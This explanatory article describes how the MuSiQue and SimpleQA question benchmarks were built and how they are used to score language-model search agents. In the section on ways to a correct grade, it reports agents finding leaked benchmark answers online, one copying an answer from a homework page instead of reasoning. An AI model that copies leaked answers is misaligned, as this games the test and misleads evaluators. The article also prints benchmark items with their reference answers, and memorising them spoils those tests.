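# Multi-hop and short-answer question benchmarks (MuSiQue, SimpleQA) as tests of language-model search agents

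## What a search agent is and how a question benchmark scores it

A search agent is a language model that issues search queries, reads the results and repeats until it answers. Commercial "deep research" products and many smaller research systems work this way. A common way to measure how well an agent searches is to run it on a benchmark, a set of questions with stored answers, and report the share it gets right. Researchers often use MuSiQue and SimpleQA for this. MuSiQue has about 25,000 questions that each depend on two to four separate facts. SimpleQA has 4,326 short questions, most of them about a single obscure fact.

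*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) tests reading comprehension by giving the model each question with a fixed set of paragraphs that contain the answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA to test recall. The model receives only the question, and ideally it answers what it can and declines the rest. Neither set was built for search agents. A search agent gets a search engine instead of MuSiQue's paragraphs, or in addition to SimpleQA's question, so the same questions test a different ability.

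The reasons for borrowing them anyway are mostly practical. A two-word answer takes little work to grade, and Wei and colleagues list fast running and fast grading among their design goals. Both sets are free to download, answers included. Using them also lets researchers compare a new system with older ones. *DLLM-Searcher* (2026), which tests diffusion language models, a different design from the usual kind, as search agents, samples 500 questions each from MuSiQue and two similar sets, citing this as the standard setup in earlier work. *Search From the Start*, from November 2026, also reports MuSiQue scores. A newly written set might fit search much better, but it would have no older scores to compare against.

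### One run, from question to grade

One MuSiQue question is "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" The answer stored with the benchmark, called the reference answer, is "pound sterling". A hop is one step of a question that needs its own fact, and a multi-hop question has two or more, with later hops depending on earlier ones. This question has three: Giles died in Belfast, Belfast is in Northern Ireland, and Northern Ireland uses the pound sterling. The dataset stores all three steps along with their supporting passages, which are the paragraphs marked as containing the needed facts. The question mentions neither Belfast nor Northern Ireland, so a search engine given the whole question has little to match except a man's name and the word "currency".

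*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents one of the simpler versions of the agent loop, which would handle this question roughly as follows. The harness (the software around the model: prompt, tools, step limits, filters and grader) puts the question into a prompt with instructions to reason whenever new information arrives, to write a query between two markers if some fact is missing, and to write the final answer between two other markers without explanation. The model writes a line or two of reasoning and then a query, such as "Billy Giles place of death", and stops at the closing marker. The harness sends the query to the search engine and adds the top three passages to the text. The model then continues writing, with all the earlier text still in its context.

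Giles was a loyalist paramilitary who served fourteen years for murder and died in 1998, and a good passage will give Belfast as his place of death. The model then searches for which part of the United Kingdom Belfast is in, reads the result, searches for the currency of Northern Ireland, and writes "pound sterling" between the answer markers. The harness extracts those two words, compares them with the reference answer, and marks the question correct because they match.

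If the model writes neither a query nor an answer, the harness of Jin and colleagues inserts a sentence telling it that its action was wrong and that it should rethink. The harness also counts the passes and ends the run at a limit, whether or not an answer has appeared. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, write the same process as a sequence:

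$$H_T = \{q, (\tau_0, a_0, o_0), \dots, (\tau_T, a_T)\}$$

Here $q$ is the question, $\tau$ a piece of reasoning, $a$ an action such as a query, and $o$ the observation that comes back. The last action is the answer, so no observation follows it. At every step the model reads the whole history so far. If the first search returns results about the wrong Billy Giles, they stay in that history, and the model reads them before writing every later query.

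An agent need not follow the three stored steps. A biography that gives the place of death as "Belfast, Northern Ireland" answers two hops at once, and few models would need to look up the currency, so a capable agent could finish after one search. The hop count is therefore only a loose guide to how much an agent searches.

The harness sets many things that the benchmark leaves open, including what the agent searches, which tools it has and how many steps it can take. Jin and colleagues search a fixed corpus, a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. *Agent Lightning* (2025) also runs MuSiQue questions against all of Wikipedia, which it counts as 21 million documents, a very different task from finding the answer in a handful of paragraphs. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a group of factuality benchmarks with its own search questions, uses live search, which queries the current web through a commercial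 engine. Every model there gets the same engine and the same description of it, since otherwise the comparison would partly measure the engine. Many deep research agents have two tools, a search that returns links with short snippets and a visit that opens a chosen page. *Search From the Start* allows at most two searches on multi-hop questions, so an agent can answer the Billy Giles question only if one page covers two hops or the model fills in a hop from memory.

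The grader is part of the harness too. Jin and colleagues use exact match, which requires the answer to equal the reference answer, ignoring trivial differences such as capitalization. "British pounds" would fail unless the benchmark stored it as an alternative. Many other evaluations use a model judge, a language model prompted to grade an answer against the reference answer. The choice of grader can affect the score more than one might expect. In *Decoupling Search from Reasoning*, Aboah Boateng, MacDonald and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4 with its provider's built-in search on HotpotQA, an older two-hop set, and asked for only the answer. In one affected run, 78.1% of the responses still opened with a phrase like "Based on the search results", and 62.3% of the responses that failed exact match contained the correct answer.

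Scores on MuSiQue can be low even with search. Using a model with 7 billion parameters, Jin and colleagues got 3.1% without search and 5.8% when the harness retrieved passages once, using the question itself as the query. Two methods that prompted a model of the same size to search in a loop scored 7.2% and 5.8%. After reinforcement learning, in which the model practised searching and earned a reward for each exactly matching answer, it scored 19.6%. For a model this small, the loop alone added very little, and most of the gain came from training the model to use it. Much larger models may well behave differently, so these figures are not a guide to what current agents can do.

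### A question that one page settles

One SimpleQA question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the reference answer is Michio Sugeno. This is a short-answer factual question, meant to have a single brief, checkable answer such as a name or a date. The agent loop is the same as before, but one search for the award's recipients should return a list by year that includes the answer, so the agent doesn't need to find one fact before it can look up another. It can still fail by reading the wrong line (John Hopfield won in 2009 and Hans-Paul Schwefel in 2011) or by trusting a bad page.

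*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cleaned SimpleQA, cut it to 1,000 questions, and classified 7.3% of those as needing several steps. For example, finding the age gap between the painter George Frederic Watts and his first wife, Ellen Terry, takes two birth dates and a subtraction.

SimpleQA is hard mainly because its facts are obscure. Wei and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of four attempts by OpenAI's models, mostly versions of GPT-4, got it wrong. A search engine removes most of that difficulty. Aboah Boateng and colleagues tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on a sample of SimpleQA. The models' average no-search accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly with no tool and no documents, was 30.8%. With their providers' own search, they averaged 87.7%.

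Besides correct and incorrect, SimpleQA has a third grade, "not attempted", for responses that decline to answer, called abstentions. That grade made sense in a test of whether models can tell what they remember from what they do not. But when a search agent abstains, it is usually because the search failed or the agent gave up.

### Four ways to a correct grade

The grader usually receives the question, the final answer and the reference answer, but not the steps the agent took. An agent can reach the answer "pound sterling" in at least four ways.

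The agent can find and combine evidence. For example, it reads that Giles died in Belfast, uses that to look for the next fact, and gives an answer that its retrieved pages support. Evaluators usually want to measure this ability.

The agent can recall the answer from model memory, also called parametric knowledge, which is what a model can state from its training alone. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, gave GPT-5 questions from HotpotQA with no documents, and it answered 50% of them. With the supporting documents it answered about 84%, so even perfect retrieval could have added only about 34 points. The 50% figure does not carry over to MuSiQue, where shortcuts are harder to find, but models can answer from memory there too. In the Billy Giles question, only the place of death is obscure. Almost any current model can supply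 the other two facts without searching, so many correct answers will combine one retrieved fact with two remembered ones.

Having a search tool does not stop an agent from relying on memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) studies this on BrowseComp, a much harder set of web-browsing questions. With all tools off, the best of six models answered 44.5% of the questions, though the measure allowed four tries per question. With tools on, more than half of the agents' queries contained key information that had first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in anything it had retrieved, so the agents were often checking a guess. An evaluator may accept this, since checking a guess against a source is reasonable, but it is a different skill from finding an unknown answer.

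A search agent can come across the benchmark's own answer online. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which the agent Tongyi Deep Research, working on a medical exam question, opened a page on the homework site Chegg that held the answer. The agent abandoned its own reasoning and copied the answer. In a sample of 100 questions from the medical benchmark MedQA, Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60. The rate is probably lower for MuSiQue and SimpleQA, because exam questions circulate on study sites far more than research datasets do. But the paper that introduced MuSiQue includes the Billy Giles question with its answer, the SimpleQA paper includes the Rosenblatt question with its answer, and both papers are on the open web. An agent that pastes either question into a live search engine could find the benchmark's answer.

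Finally, the agent can guess well or benefit from a lenient grader. Someone who has never heard of Billy Giles might still suppose from the name that he was British and answer "pound sterling". An agent that confuses him with a namesake who died in Leeds would get the same grade. Evaluators sometimes encourage guessing. Epoch AI, a research group that uses *SimpleQA Verified* to compare many models, tells each model in the prompt that a wrong answer carries no penalty and asks for its "single best guess". Across the models that Epoch AI retested, adding this instruction cut the average share of declined questions from 15% to under 1%. This makes it easier to compare models that decline at different rates, but it also means that more lucky guesses count as correct.

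The original SimpleQA grader, itself a language model, can vary in how leniently it grades the same response. Haas and colleagues had it grade the same responses ten times each, then read the ones where its grades disagreed most. One of these answered a question about how many stars per hour the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify by 1913. The reference answer is 200, and the response gave 180. The grader marked it correct in some of the ten gradings but not in others.

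A reported score adds all of this together. Subtracting no-search accuracy, which leaves 56.9 points in the SimpleQA figures above, gives a fair estimate of what search added overall, but not of the share of questions that the agents answered from evidence. The subtraction removes questions where an agent properly looked up a fact it could also have recalled, and it still counts answers copied from a leaked page. Search can also lead a model to a wrong answer on a question it would otherwise have got right. When *LiveBrowseComp* removed every document that supported the correct answer and left the search tool running, the model that had scored 44.5% from memory fell to 8.0%.

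## How multi-hop questions are built

How many searches a multi-hop question actually takes depends on how the benchmark's makers chose the facts and worded the question. Four multi-hop benchmarks that come up often in work on search agents, HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA, Bamboogle and MuSiQue, were built very differently.

*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) is the oldest of the four. Yang and colleagues started from Wikipedia's hyperlinks, because a link in an article's first paragraph usually marks a relation between the two subjects. They sampled pairs of linked articles, showed both opening paragraphs to paid crowd workers, and asked for a question that needed both. Their example asks when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born. A reader first has to identify Thom Yorke, whom the question doesn't name. They call such a connecting person or thing the bridge entity. About a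 quarter of the time, the workers instead received two items from a list of similar things and wrote a comparison question, such as which of two basketball players had played for more NBA teams. The set has 112,779 questions, nearly all with two hops.

Comparison questions are much easier to search for than bridge questions. They name both subjects, so an agent can look both up straight away, while a bridge question doesn't name the subject of the next lookup. Yang and colleagues measured their baseline model by token F1, which gives partial credit for words that overlap with the reference answer. On bridge questions, the model scored 59 when it received ten paragraphs that included the two it needed, and 30 when it had to retrieve paragraphs from all of Wikipedia. On comparison questions, its score fell only from 55 to 51.

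Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, used templates instead of crowd workers. Their dataset, 2WikiMultihopQA, draws on Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples such as (La La Land, distributor, Summit Entertainment). A program finds a second triple that starts where the first ends, such as the one naming Bernd Eichinger as Summit's founder, and fills in a template to ask who founded the company that distributed La La Land. For some questions it also applies one of 28 logical rules, for example that a father's father is a paternal grandfather. These questions can look as if they need only one step, as in "Who is the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter?" The dataset has 192,606 questions. Most have two hops, but 40,160 draw on four paragraphs because they compare two bridge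 entities, for example by asking which of two films has the older director.

Ho and colleagues checked that the paragraph on the starting entity mentions the bridge but not the answer. But they used only the summary of each Wikipedia article, so a search agent that opens the full article on the 7th Earl could also find his grandfather there. An agent can also score points by guessing, since 31.2% of the answers are "yes" or "no". When Ho and colleagues checked 100 questions by hand, they found 8 where the text did not support the stored fact. In their example of this problem, the program matched a sentence calling Rakel Dink head of the Hrant Dink Foundation to the fact that Hrant Dink was her husband.

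Bamboogle is much smaller, with 125 two-hop questions, all written by people. *ParallelSearch* (2025), a paper on training search agents, describes the method. Annotators read random Wikipedia articles and combined two unrelated facts about each subject into a question. For example, Voyager 2 was the first probe to approach Uranus and flew on a Titan IIIE rocket, which gives "What rocket was the first spacecraft that ever approached Uranus launched on?" The annotators then ran every question through an internet search engine and dropped those for which the highlighted answer above the results was correct. This is the only one of the four sets whose makers tested finished questions against a search engine. But they searched for each question whole, and an agent that splits it into two queries should have a much easier time. The set is also so small that one answer changes the score by 0.8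 percentage points.

### Two-step questions with one-step answers

Trivedi and colleagues built MuSiQue because many questions in older multi-hop datasets could be answered without completing every step. Their example is a HotpotQA question that asks which satirical novel made the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect* famous. A reader is supposed to identify the author as Kurt Vonnegut and then look for his novel. But only one person in the ten paragraphs supplied with the question is best known for a satirical novel, so a model can answer correctly while ignoring *Armageddon in Retrospect*. In a question they give as a contrast, the paragraphs mention three people who are each best known for a novel, so a model has to identify which author the question means.

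This was a common problem in HotpotQA. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) built a model that could not combine information across paragraphs. It read each of the ten paragraphs separately, produced an answer from each, and returned the answer from the paragraph that seemed most likely to contain one. It scored 67 F1, compared with about 70 for the best published system. It still scored 52 when each question was cut to five words, starting from the question word. People often didn't need both paragraphs either. On 200 bridge questions, graduate students scored 87 F1 with all ten paragraphs and 82 with one of the two necessary paragraphs missing.

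Min and colleagues then sorted 100 bridge questions by hand and found that only 27 needed both steps. In another 35, the distractors (the irrelevant paragraphs) were too easy to rule out. One of these questions asks which government position an actress held, and only one actress in the ten paragraphs had held any. In 26 more, part of the question was redundant. A question about the founder of Kaiser Ventures also describes him as the father of modern American shipbuilding, but the company had only one founder, so a reader can skip the description. Eight needed a single fact, and four had wrong or ambiguous answers. Yang and colleagues had estimated that about 6% of questions were single-step, after reading 100 questions of both kinds. They judged how many steps a question's wording called for, whereas Min and colleagues judged whether someone with the ten paragraphs could find the answer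 without taking both steps.

A search agent is not given the ten paragraphs, so most of the 35 weak-distractor questions probably do need two steps. Wikipedia has many actresses who held a government position, for example. The redundant and single-fact questions stay easy in any collection, so roughly a third of HotpotQA's bridge questions can be answered with one good query. *RASER* (2026), which studies when a system should retrieve a second time, uses HotpotQA as a control because one round of retrieval already handles many of its questions.

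The single-paragraph model showed that shortcuts exist, but not how far ordinary models rely on them. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) set out to measure this in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, published the year before MuSiQue. They call it disconnected reasoning when a model reaches the answer without using one supporting fact to select or interpret another. To detect it in a two-fact question, they run the model twice, deleting a different fact each time and leaving everything else in place, and keep whichever answer the model scored higher. If that answer is correct, the model reached it without ever having both facts in its input. For longer questions, they try every way of dividing the facts into two groups and count disconnected reasoning if any division passes the test.

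XLNet, a strong model of the time, had an F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA, but only 17.5 points of that came from connecting facts. A much simpler, older kind of network got about as many points that way, so most of the apparent progress between the two models came from getting better at shortcuts.

### Connected reasoning

MuSiQue's questions are meant to require what the paper calls connected reasoning, which means that a model should be unable to skip steps or get any step right without the results of the steps it depends on.

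Suppose a model gets each step right with probability $p$ when it has the earlier answers, and the steps are independent. Its probability of answering a $k$-step question is then at most $p^k$. With $p = 0.8$, that is 0.64 for two steps, 0.51 for three and 0.41 for four. Now suppose the model can also skip to the last step and answer it without the earlier answers, with probability $r$. The number of earlier steps doesn't affect $r$, because the model never attempts them.

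If $r = 0.5$, the model does better on two-step questions by following the steps. On three-step questions the two approaches are nearly tied, and on four-step questions skipping to the end succeeds more often, 0.5 against 0.41. Adding steps would then make the benchmark a worse test of multi-step reasoning, even though it looks harder. To avoid this, $r$ has to be below $p^k$, which is 0.41 for four-step questions in this example. Treating the steps as independent is a simplification, and a search agent that can notice a mistake and search again may beat $p^k$. The comparison still shows why a benchmark's makers need to control the shortcut directly rather than just add steps.

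The connection between steps also makes these questions a test of searching in sequence. An agent cannot write a good query about Northern Ireland's currency before it knows that Northern Ireland is the place in question. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) tested one retrieval system on 6,404 individual steps from MuSiQue and found that the retrieved passages were enough to answer only 49.1% of them. The share was lower for later steps, which ask about things that are unknown until the earlier steps are answered.

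Trivedi and colleagues turned the idea into a condition that a program can check. They draw each question as a graph $G_Q$. Its nodes are the steps $q_i$, with answers $a_i$, and an edge from $q_j$ to $q_i$ means that step $i$ uses the answer to step $j$. A question passes if

$$\forall (q_j,q_i)\in \mathrm{edges}(G_Q):\; M(q_i^{m_j};\,C)\neq a_i \quad\land\quad \forall q_i\in \mathrm{nodes}(G_Q):\; M(q_i;\,\phi)\neq a_i$$

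Here $M$ is a strong question-answering model, $C$ is the set of paragraphs supplied with the question, $\phi$ means no paragraphs, and $q_i^{m_j}$ is step $i$ with the earlier answer $a_j$ blanked out. The left half requires $M$ to fail on a step when the earlier answer is missing, even with all the paragraphs. In the Billy Giles question, $M$ would be given "What is the unit of currency in ___?" and should not be able to pick out "pound sterling". The right half requires $M$ to fail on the complete step when it has no paragraphs, so that it cannot recall the answer or guess it from the wording. Both results depend on which model is used as $M$.

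### MuSiQue's construction, step by step

Trivedi and colleagues built MuSiQue's multi-hop questions by joining existing single-step questions, whereas HotpotQA's crowdworkers wrote whole two-hop questions. The single-step questions came from five datasets based on English Wikipedia, including SQuAD and Natural Questions. Each dataset pairs every question with a paragraph that contains its answer.

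MuSiQue filtered its single-step questions before combining them, because errors compound. If 5% of single-step questions were faulty, about 19% of four-step questions would contain at least one fault. The paper used five trained reading models and removed any question for which none of them produced even one word of the stored answer. It also removed questions whose paragraph had fewer than 20 words, which were too easy, or more than 300. As a result, at least one model from 2021 could at least partly answer each remaining step when given the right paragraph. Most of MuSiQue's difficulty must therefore come from joining the steps and finding the paragraphs.

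Next they looked for pairs in which the answer to one question is a named entity that appears in the other. For example, the answer to "At what location did Billy Giles die?" is Belfast, which appears in "What part of the UK is Belfast located in?" Two mentions of a name can refer to different things, so each pair had to pass three automatic checks: a tagger had to label both mentions as the same kind of entity, a Wikipedia search had to return the same top result for both, and an entity-linking model had to match both to the same article. When crowd workers later checked the pairs, they rejected only 8%.

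The disconnection filter then enforced the condition, at least approximately. For the question that opens a pair, two models tried to answer with no paragraph, and the question stayed only if their answers' average word overlap with the stored answer was below 0.5. For the follow-on question, Trivedi and colleagues blanked out the shared entity and gave two models the right paragraph mixed with nine distractors. They kept the question if the average overlap was at most 0.25, or at most 0.75 if the models sometimes failed to identify the supporting paragraph. That allowance is fairly generous, since a model can get an answer mostly right without pointing to the correct paragraph. They chose the cutoffs by reading sample predictions, and stricter ones would have left a smaller dataset. Even so, only 26.5% of the follow-on questions survived, compared with 74.5% of the opening ones, because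 most follow-on questions were too easy to answer without the step before.

The surviving pairs link up into longer questions of two to four steps, in six shapes. These are Trivedi and colleagues' own examples:

| Hops | How the steps connect | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Straight chain | First president of Namibia (Sam Nujoma) → his successor | Hifikepunye Pohamba |
| 3 | Straight chain | Billy Giles's place of death (Belfast) → part of the UK (Northern Ireland) → currency | pound sterling |
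| 3 | Two separate steps feed the last | Source of the word "McDonaldization" (McDonald's) and Horndean's country (England) → year the first one opened there | 1974 |
| 4 | Straight chain | Who brought Louis XVI style to the court (Marie Antoinette) → her mother (Maria Theresa) → city of the mother's death (Vienna) → year Napoleon occupied it | 1805 |
| 4 | Two separate steps feed the third, which feeds the last | Aruba's continent (South America) and Prazeres's country (Portugal) → Portuguese colony there (Brazil) → number of Germans living in it | 5 million |
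| 4 | A two-step chain and a separate step feed the last | Place with Philipsburg as capital (Saint Martin) → its region (Caribbean), and who captured Malakoff (the French) → year they arrived | 1625 |

Most of the dataset is simpler than the table suggests. In *CONRAG*, Bänziger, Laguna and colleagues (2026) counted the straight chains in the development set, the held-out part that many later evaluations use. All 1,252 two-hop questions are chains, as are 568 of the 760 three-hop questions and 246 of the 405 four-hop questions. Only the remaining questions, about one in seven, have branches that an agent can usefully search at the same time.

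Trivedi and colleagues split the data so that no single-step question, intermediate answer or paragraph in the training set appears in the development or test sets. The final dataset has 24,814 questions: 19,938 for training, 2,417 for development and 2,459 for testing. These questions use only 7,676 supporting paragraphs and 4,132 distinct final answers, so the dataset is less varied than one might expect from its size.

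Each MuSiQue question comes with 20 paragraphs. Two to four support the answer, and the rest are distractors. A search program found the distractors using the text of the question's steps with the intermediate answers removed. Trivedi and colleagues drew them from the supporting paragraphs of other single-step questions, because a model might otherwise learn to recognise a supporting paragraph by its style. Search agents usually work without these 20 paragraphs, so the distractors do not guard against shortcuts when the questions are used to test agents.

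People wrote the wording only after that. Trivedi and colleagues chose 17 of the 100 crowd workers who tried out. The workers saw the steps, their paragraphs and the links between them, and wrote one question that used all the steps. They earned 25 to 60 cents per question, depending on length. The wording can be awkward. One question in the table above, about Germans in Brazil, refers to Brazil as "the colonial holding in Aruba's continent that was governed by Prazeres's country". *Semi-Structured Chain-of-Thought* (2023) followed earlier work in using only the two-hop questions, and noted that many of the longer ones are unnatural and hard even for people to understand. Some are also ambiguous, which affects how far a grader can trust the reference answers.

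Finally, Trivedi and colleagues made an unanswerable twin for every question by picking one step at random and removing every paragraph that contained that step's answer. A model must then answer the question and predict whether the paragraphs are sufficient, and it gets no credit for a pair unless it judges sufficiency correctly for both twins. This roughly doubles the dataset and catches shortcuts very well. A model that reads only one paragraph scored 35.7 F1 on the ordinary test questions and 2.3 on the pairs. The twins make little sense for a search agent, because it can search for the missing information. The numbers that follow are for the ordinary, answerable questions.

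### The 2021 tests

To test whether this work had limited shortcuts, Trivedi and colleagues trained models on 20,000 questions from each of three sets. Three of the models had to answer without information they should have needed. One was given no paragraphs, one was given no question, and one could use only a single paragraph for its answer. They also computed a disconnected-reasoning score, using the method from their 2020 paper, and hired people to answer a sample of the questions.

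| Answer F1 | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with the question only | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| Model with the paragraphs only | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
| Model that answers from one paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Disconnected-reasoning score | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |
| People | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |

Models scored far lower on MuSiQue than on 2WikiMultihopQA when part of the input was withheld. On 2WikiMultihopQA, a model could get half the available F1 without reading the question, which shows how predictable the template-written questions and answers were. MuSiQue's disconnected-reasoning score of 37.8 is well above zero, so its construction reduced shortcuts without removing them. The best model scored 49.8 on MuSiQue, about 28 points below people, while the best model on 2WikiMultihopQA was within four points of them. People also scored lower on MuSiQue, at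 78.0, so some of its difficulty probably comes from the wording or the stored answers rather than the reasoning.

Results by number of hops fit the argument about $p^k$. A model that broke each question into steps and answered them in order scored 57.9 on two-hop questions, 47.9 on three-hop and 28.1 on four-hop. A model that read everything at once scored around 42 regardless of the number of hops. One would expect such flat scores from a model that often skips to the last step, although Trivedi and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

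They also rebuilt the dataset with parts of the procedure removed. Without the disconnection filter, the one-paragraph model's score rose from 32.0 to 59.2, close to its score on 2WikiMultihopQA. A language model wrote the wording of these unfiltered questions, so the comparison is slightly uneven. Replacing the careful split with a random one had an even larger effect. The one-paragraph model scored 85.1, and the model that was not given the question scored 69.5, presumably because its training data contained many of the same steps and answers.

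The choice of distractors also affected how well the model could pick out the supporting paragraphs without seeing the question. Its F1 was 66.4 when Trivedi and colleagues drew the distractors in each set of 20 paragraphs from all of Wikipedia, and zero when they drew them from other questions' supporting paragraphs.

### The same questions with stronger models

All of these filters used models from around 2021, mainly Longformer, so a MuSiQue question is connected only relative to what those models could do. The guarantee was already imperfect at publication. When Trivedi and colleagues repeated the filter on the development questions with models trained on the finished dataset, only 79.0% of the follow-on steps passed again.

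Current models can answer every step of the Billy Giles question from memory except the place of death, which shows how little some of the filtering means now. The middle step, "What part of the UK is Belfast located in?", is the first question in a pair with the currency question, so it was kept only because two models did badly on it when given no paragraph. Trivedi and colleagues ran that test only on the first question of each pair, so they never ran it on the final step, about the currency. Nothing in the construction would prevent current models from answering whole questions without search, but how many they can answer has to be measured.

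Scores rose slowly at first. *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA* (Ramesh, Sreedhar and Hu, 2023) reported the best results up to then, with an F1 of 56.9 on the development set. In *REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max averaged 87.4% correct on 790 MuSiQue questions given with their paragraphs. The researchers then deleted one supporting paragraph at a time. This should make a question with connected steps unanswerable, but accuracy fell only to 65.4%. Deleting a similar amount of irrelevant text changed almost nothing, so the models did make some use of the supporting paragraphs.

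Among questions that a model had answered correctly, deleting a supporting paragraph led to a wrong answer 27.4% of the time on MuSiQue, compared with 17.0% on 2WikiMultihopQA and 16.6% on HotpotQA. MuSiQue still does better than the two older sets, as it did in 2021, but on all three the model usually answers correctly without a paragraph that the question supposedly requires.

These deletions cannot show how a model answered correctly without the paragraph. It might have remembered the fact, found it in another paragraph, or picked the only answer of the right type. Tao and colleagues tried to repair a sample of 73 questions by replacing the real names with invented ones and rewriting the evidence to match, so that models could not rely on memory. The share of correct answers lost after a deletion rose from 23.3% to 57.9%. Memory was probably a large part of the problem, although the rewriting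 also split some facts into several pieces, which may have made those facts harder to do without.

They then added complete false trails. For a question about a museum that shows a manuscript by a man's son, the paragraphs now also describe a manuscript by his nephew in another museum. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) had already found that such trails mislead large language models, including GPT-4. With both invented names and false trails, the share on the 73 questions reached 91.3%. Given all the evidence, the three models still answered most of the rebuilt questions correctly, with accuracies between 68.5% and 83.5% on the full set of 790.

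So researchers can still write questions that current models have to work through step by step, at least when the paragraphs come with the question. Writing such questions for an agent that searches the web is harder, because the invented people exist only in Tao and colleagues' rewritten paragraphs. An agent could find them only in a private collection that contains those paragraphs.

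## How short factual questions are built

MuSiQue combines existing questions, whereas for SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues had annotators, whom OpenAI calls AI trainers, write every question from scratch. Because SimpleQA's questions have few steps to connect, the effort went into making the answers easy to grade and the facts hard for a model to remember.

### Writing and checking the questions

Each question had to have one indisputable answer, so its wording had to specify the kind of answer. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" fails because "Chicago" and "the law firm Sidley & Austin" are both correct, so a trainer had to ask which city or which company. Likewise, trainers wrote "what year" or "what date" instead of "when".

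The answer also had to stay the same over time. A question about Meredith's partner in the television series *Grey's Anatomy* has to name a season, because later seasons could change the answer. Trainers could not add "as of 2023" instead, because Wei and colleagues thought this would make the questions contrived. Every question had to be answerable at the end of 2023, so that a model whose training data stopped then would not be at a disadvantage. Trainers also had to link to a web page that supported the answer.

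ChatGPT-based classifiers then flagged questions that broke the rules, such as those missing a unit, for revision. A second trainer answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer, and judged whether it had a single answer that would not change over time. Wei and colleagues dropped the question if the two answers differed or the second trainer had doubts. They also required the two to four pages that the trainers found for each question to come from at least two different websites.

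Requiring two websites makes it less likely that both trainers copied the same mistake, but many websites repeat what Wikipedia says. Wikipedia is a source for about 3,500 of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. Fandom, which hosts fan-written encyclopedias, is the next most common, with 410. An agent that can search only Wikipedia could find a source for about four in five questions, provided its copy is recent enough.

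### Hard to remember, easy to look up

The trainers graded four model responses to each new question and had to write a different question if none of the responses was wrong. Near the end of the project, Wei and colleagues replaced one of the GPT-4 models with GPT-3.5 to let in slightly easier questions, so that the set could also distinguish between smaller models.

This is adversarial selection, which means choosing questions because particular models fail on them. The rule itself was fairly mild. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, never declines, and gives four independent responses. The question then survives with probability

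$$1 - p^4$$

which is 34% for $p = 0.9$ and 94% for $p = 0.5$. A filter like that removes questions the models nearly always get right and keeps almost everything else. But GPT-4o answered only 38.2% of the finished set, so the trainers must have gone well beyond the minimum and looked for facts that the models rarely knew.

Refusals did not count as wrong answers, so if all four responses were refusals, the trainer had to start again. This rule favored questions to which models give plausible wrong answers. That may partly explain why 32.8% of the answers are dates and 24.1% are people's names, since a model can easily produce a believable date or name.

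Wei and colleagues also checked whether the questions were hard only for OpenAI's models. They were hard for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet too, which answered 28.9% correctly, a smaller share than GPT-4o, though it also declined to answer far more often.

SimpleQA had no counterpart to Bamboogle's search-engine test, so nobody measured how hard the answers were to find. Most of its rules make a question easier to look up. One question asks for the day, month and year in which the RIAA, the American record industry's trade body, certified Carrie Underwood's album "Cry Pretty" Gold. Few people would remember the answer, October 23, 2018, but the question contains the words to type into a search engine: the artist, the album and the certification. Two trainers had also already found the date online.

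### The check on 1,000 questions

After fixing the set, Wei and colleagues drew 1,000 questions at random and had a third trainer answer them. A ChatGPT grader marked 94.4% of those answers as matching the reference answer. Wei and colleagues read the other 56 themselves:

| What had gone wrong | Answers |
|---|---|
| The grader had rejected a correct answer | 15 |
| The third trainer had answered only part of the question | 7 |
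| The third trainer had contradicted their own source | 6 |
| The question or its reference answer had a real fault | 28 |

They estimated from the last row that about 3% of SimpleQA is faulty. Some questions were ambiguous, such as one that asked for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying. For others, reputable sources disagreed. History.com and Wikipedia, for example, give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. Some questions had more than one right answer, such as one about when John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was shown at the Pacific National Exhibition, which happened in both 2014 and 2015.

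The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because Wei and colleagues read only the answers that the grader rejected. If all three trainers relied on the same mistaken page, their answers would agree and nobody would check them.

The check also gives a rough human score. The third trainer, who looked things up and cited sources much as a search agent does, scored 94.4%, or 95.9% once the grader's mistakes were corrected. If about 3% of the questions are faulty, an agent that always found the truth would score around 97%, or more if some of its answers happened to match faulty reference answers.

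### From 4,326 questions to 1,000

Haas and colleagues at Google thought SimpleQA was too repetitive and noisy, so they cut it down in stages to build SimpleQA Verified. At each stage, they measured Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score without tools. This metric, taken from SimpleQA, combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share correct among those attempted.

| Stage | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro, F-score |
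|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove questions with similar meanings | 2,871 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions with similar wording | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions whose sources restrict AI crawlers | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance answer types and topics | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Resolve conflicting sources, non-numeric answers | 1,117 | 56.1 |
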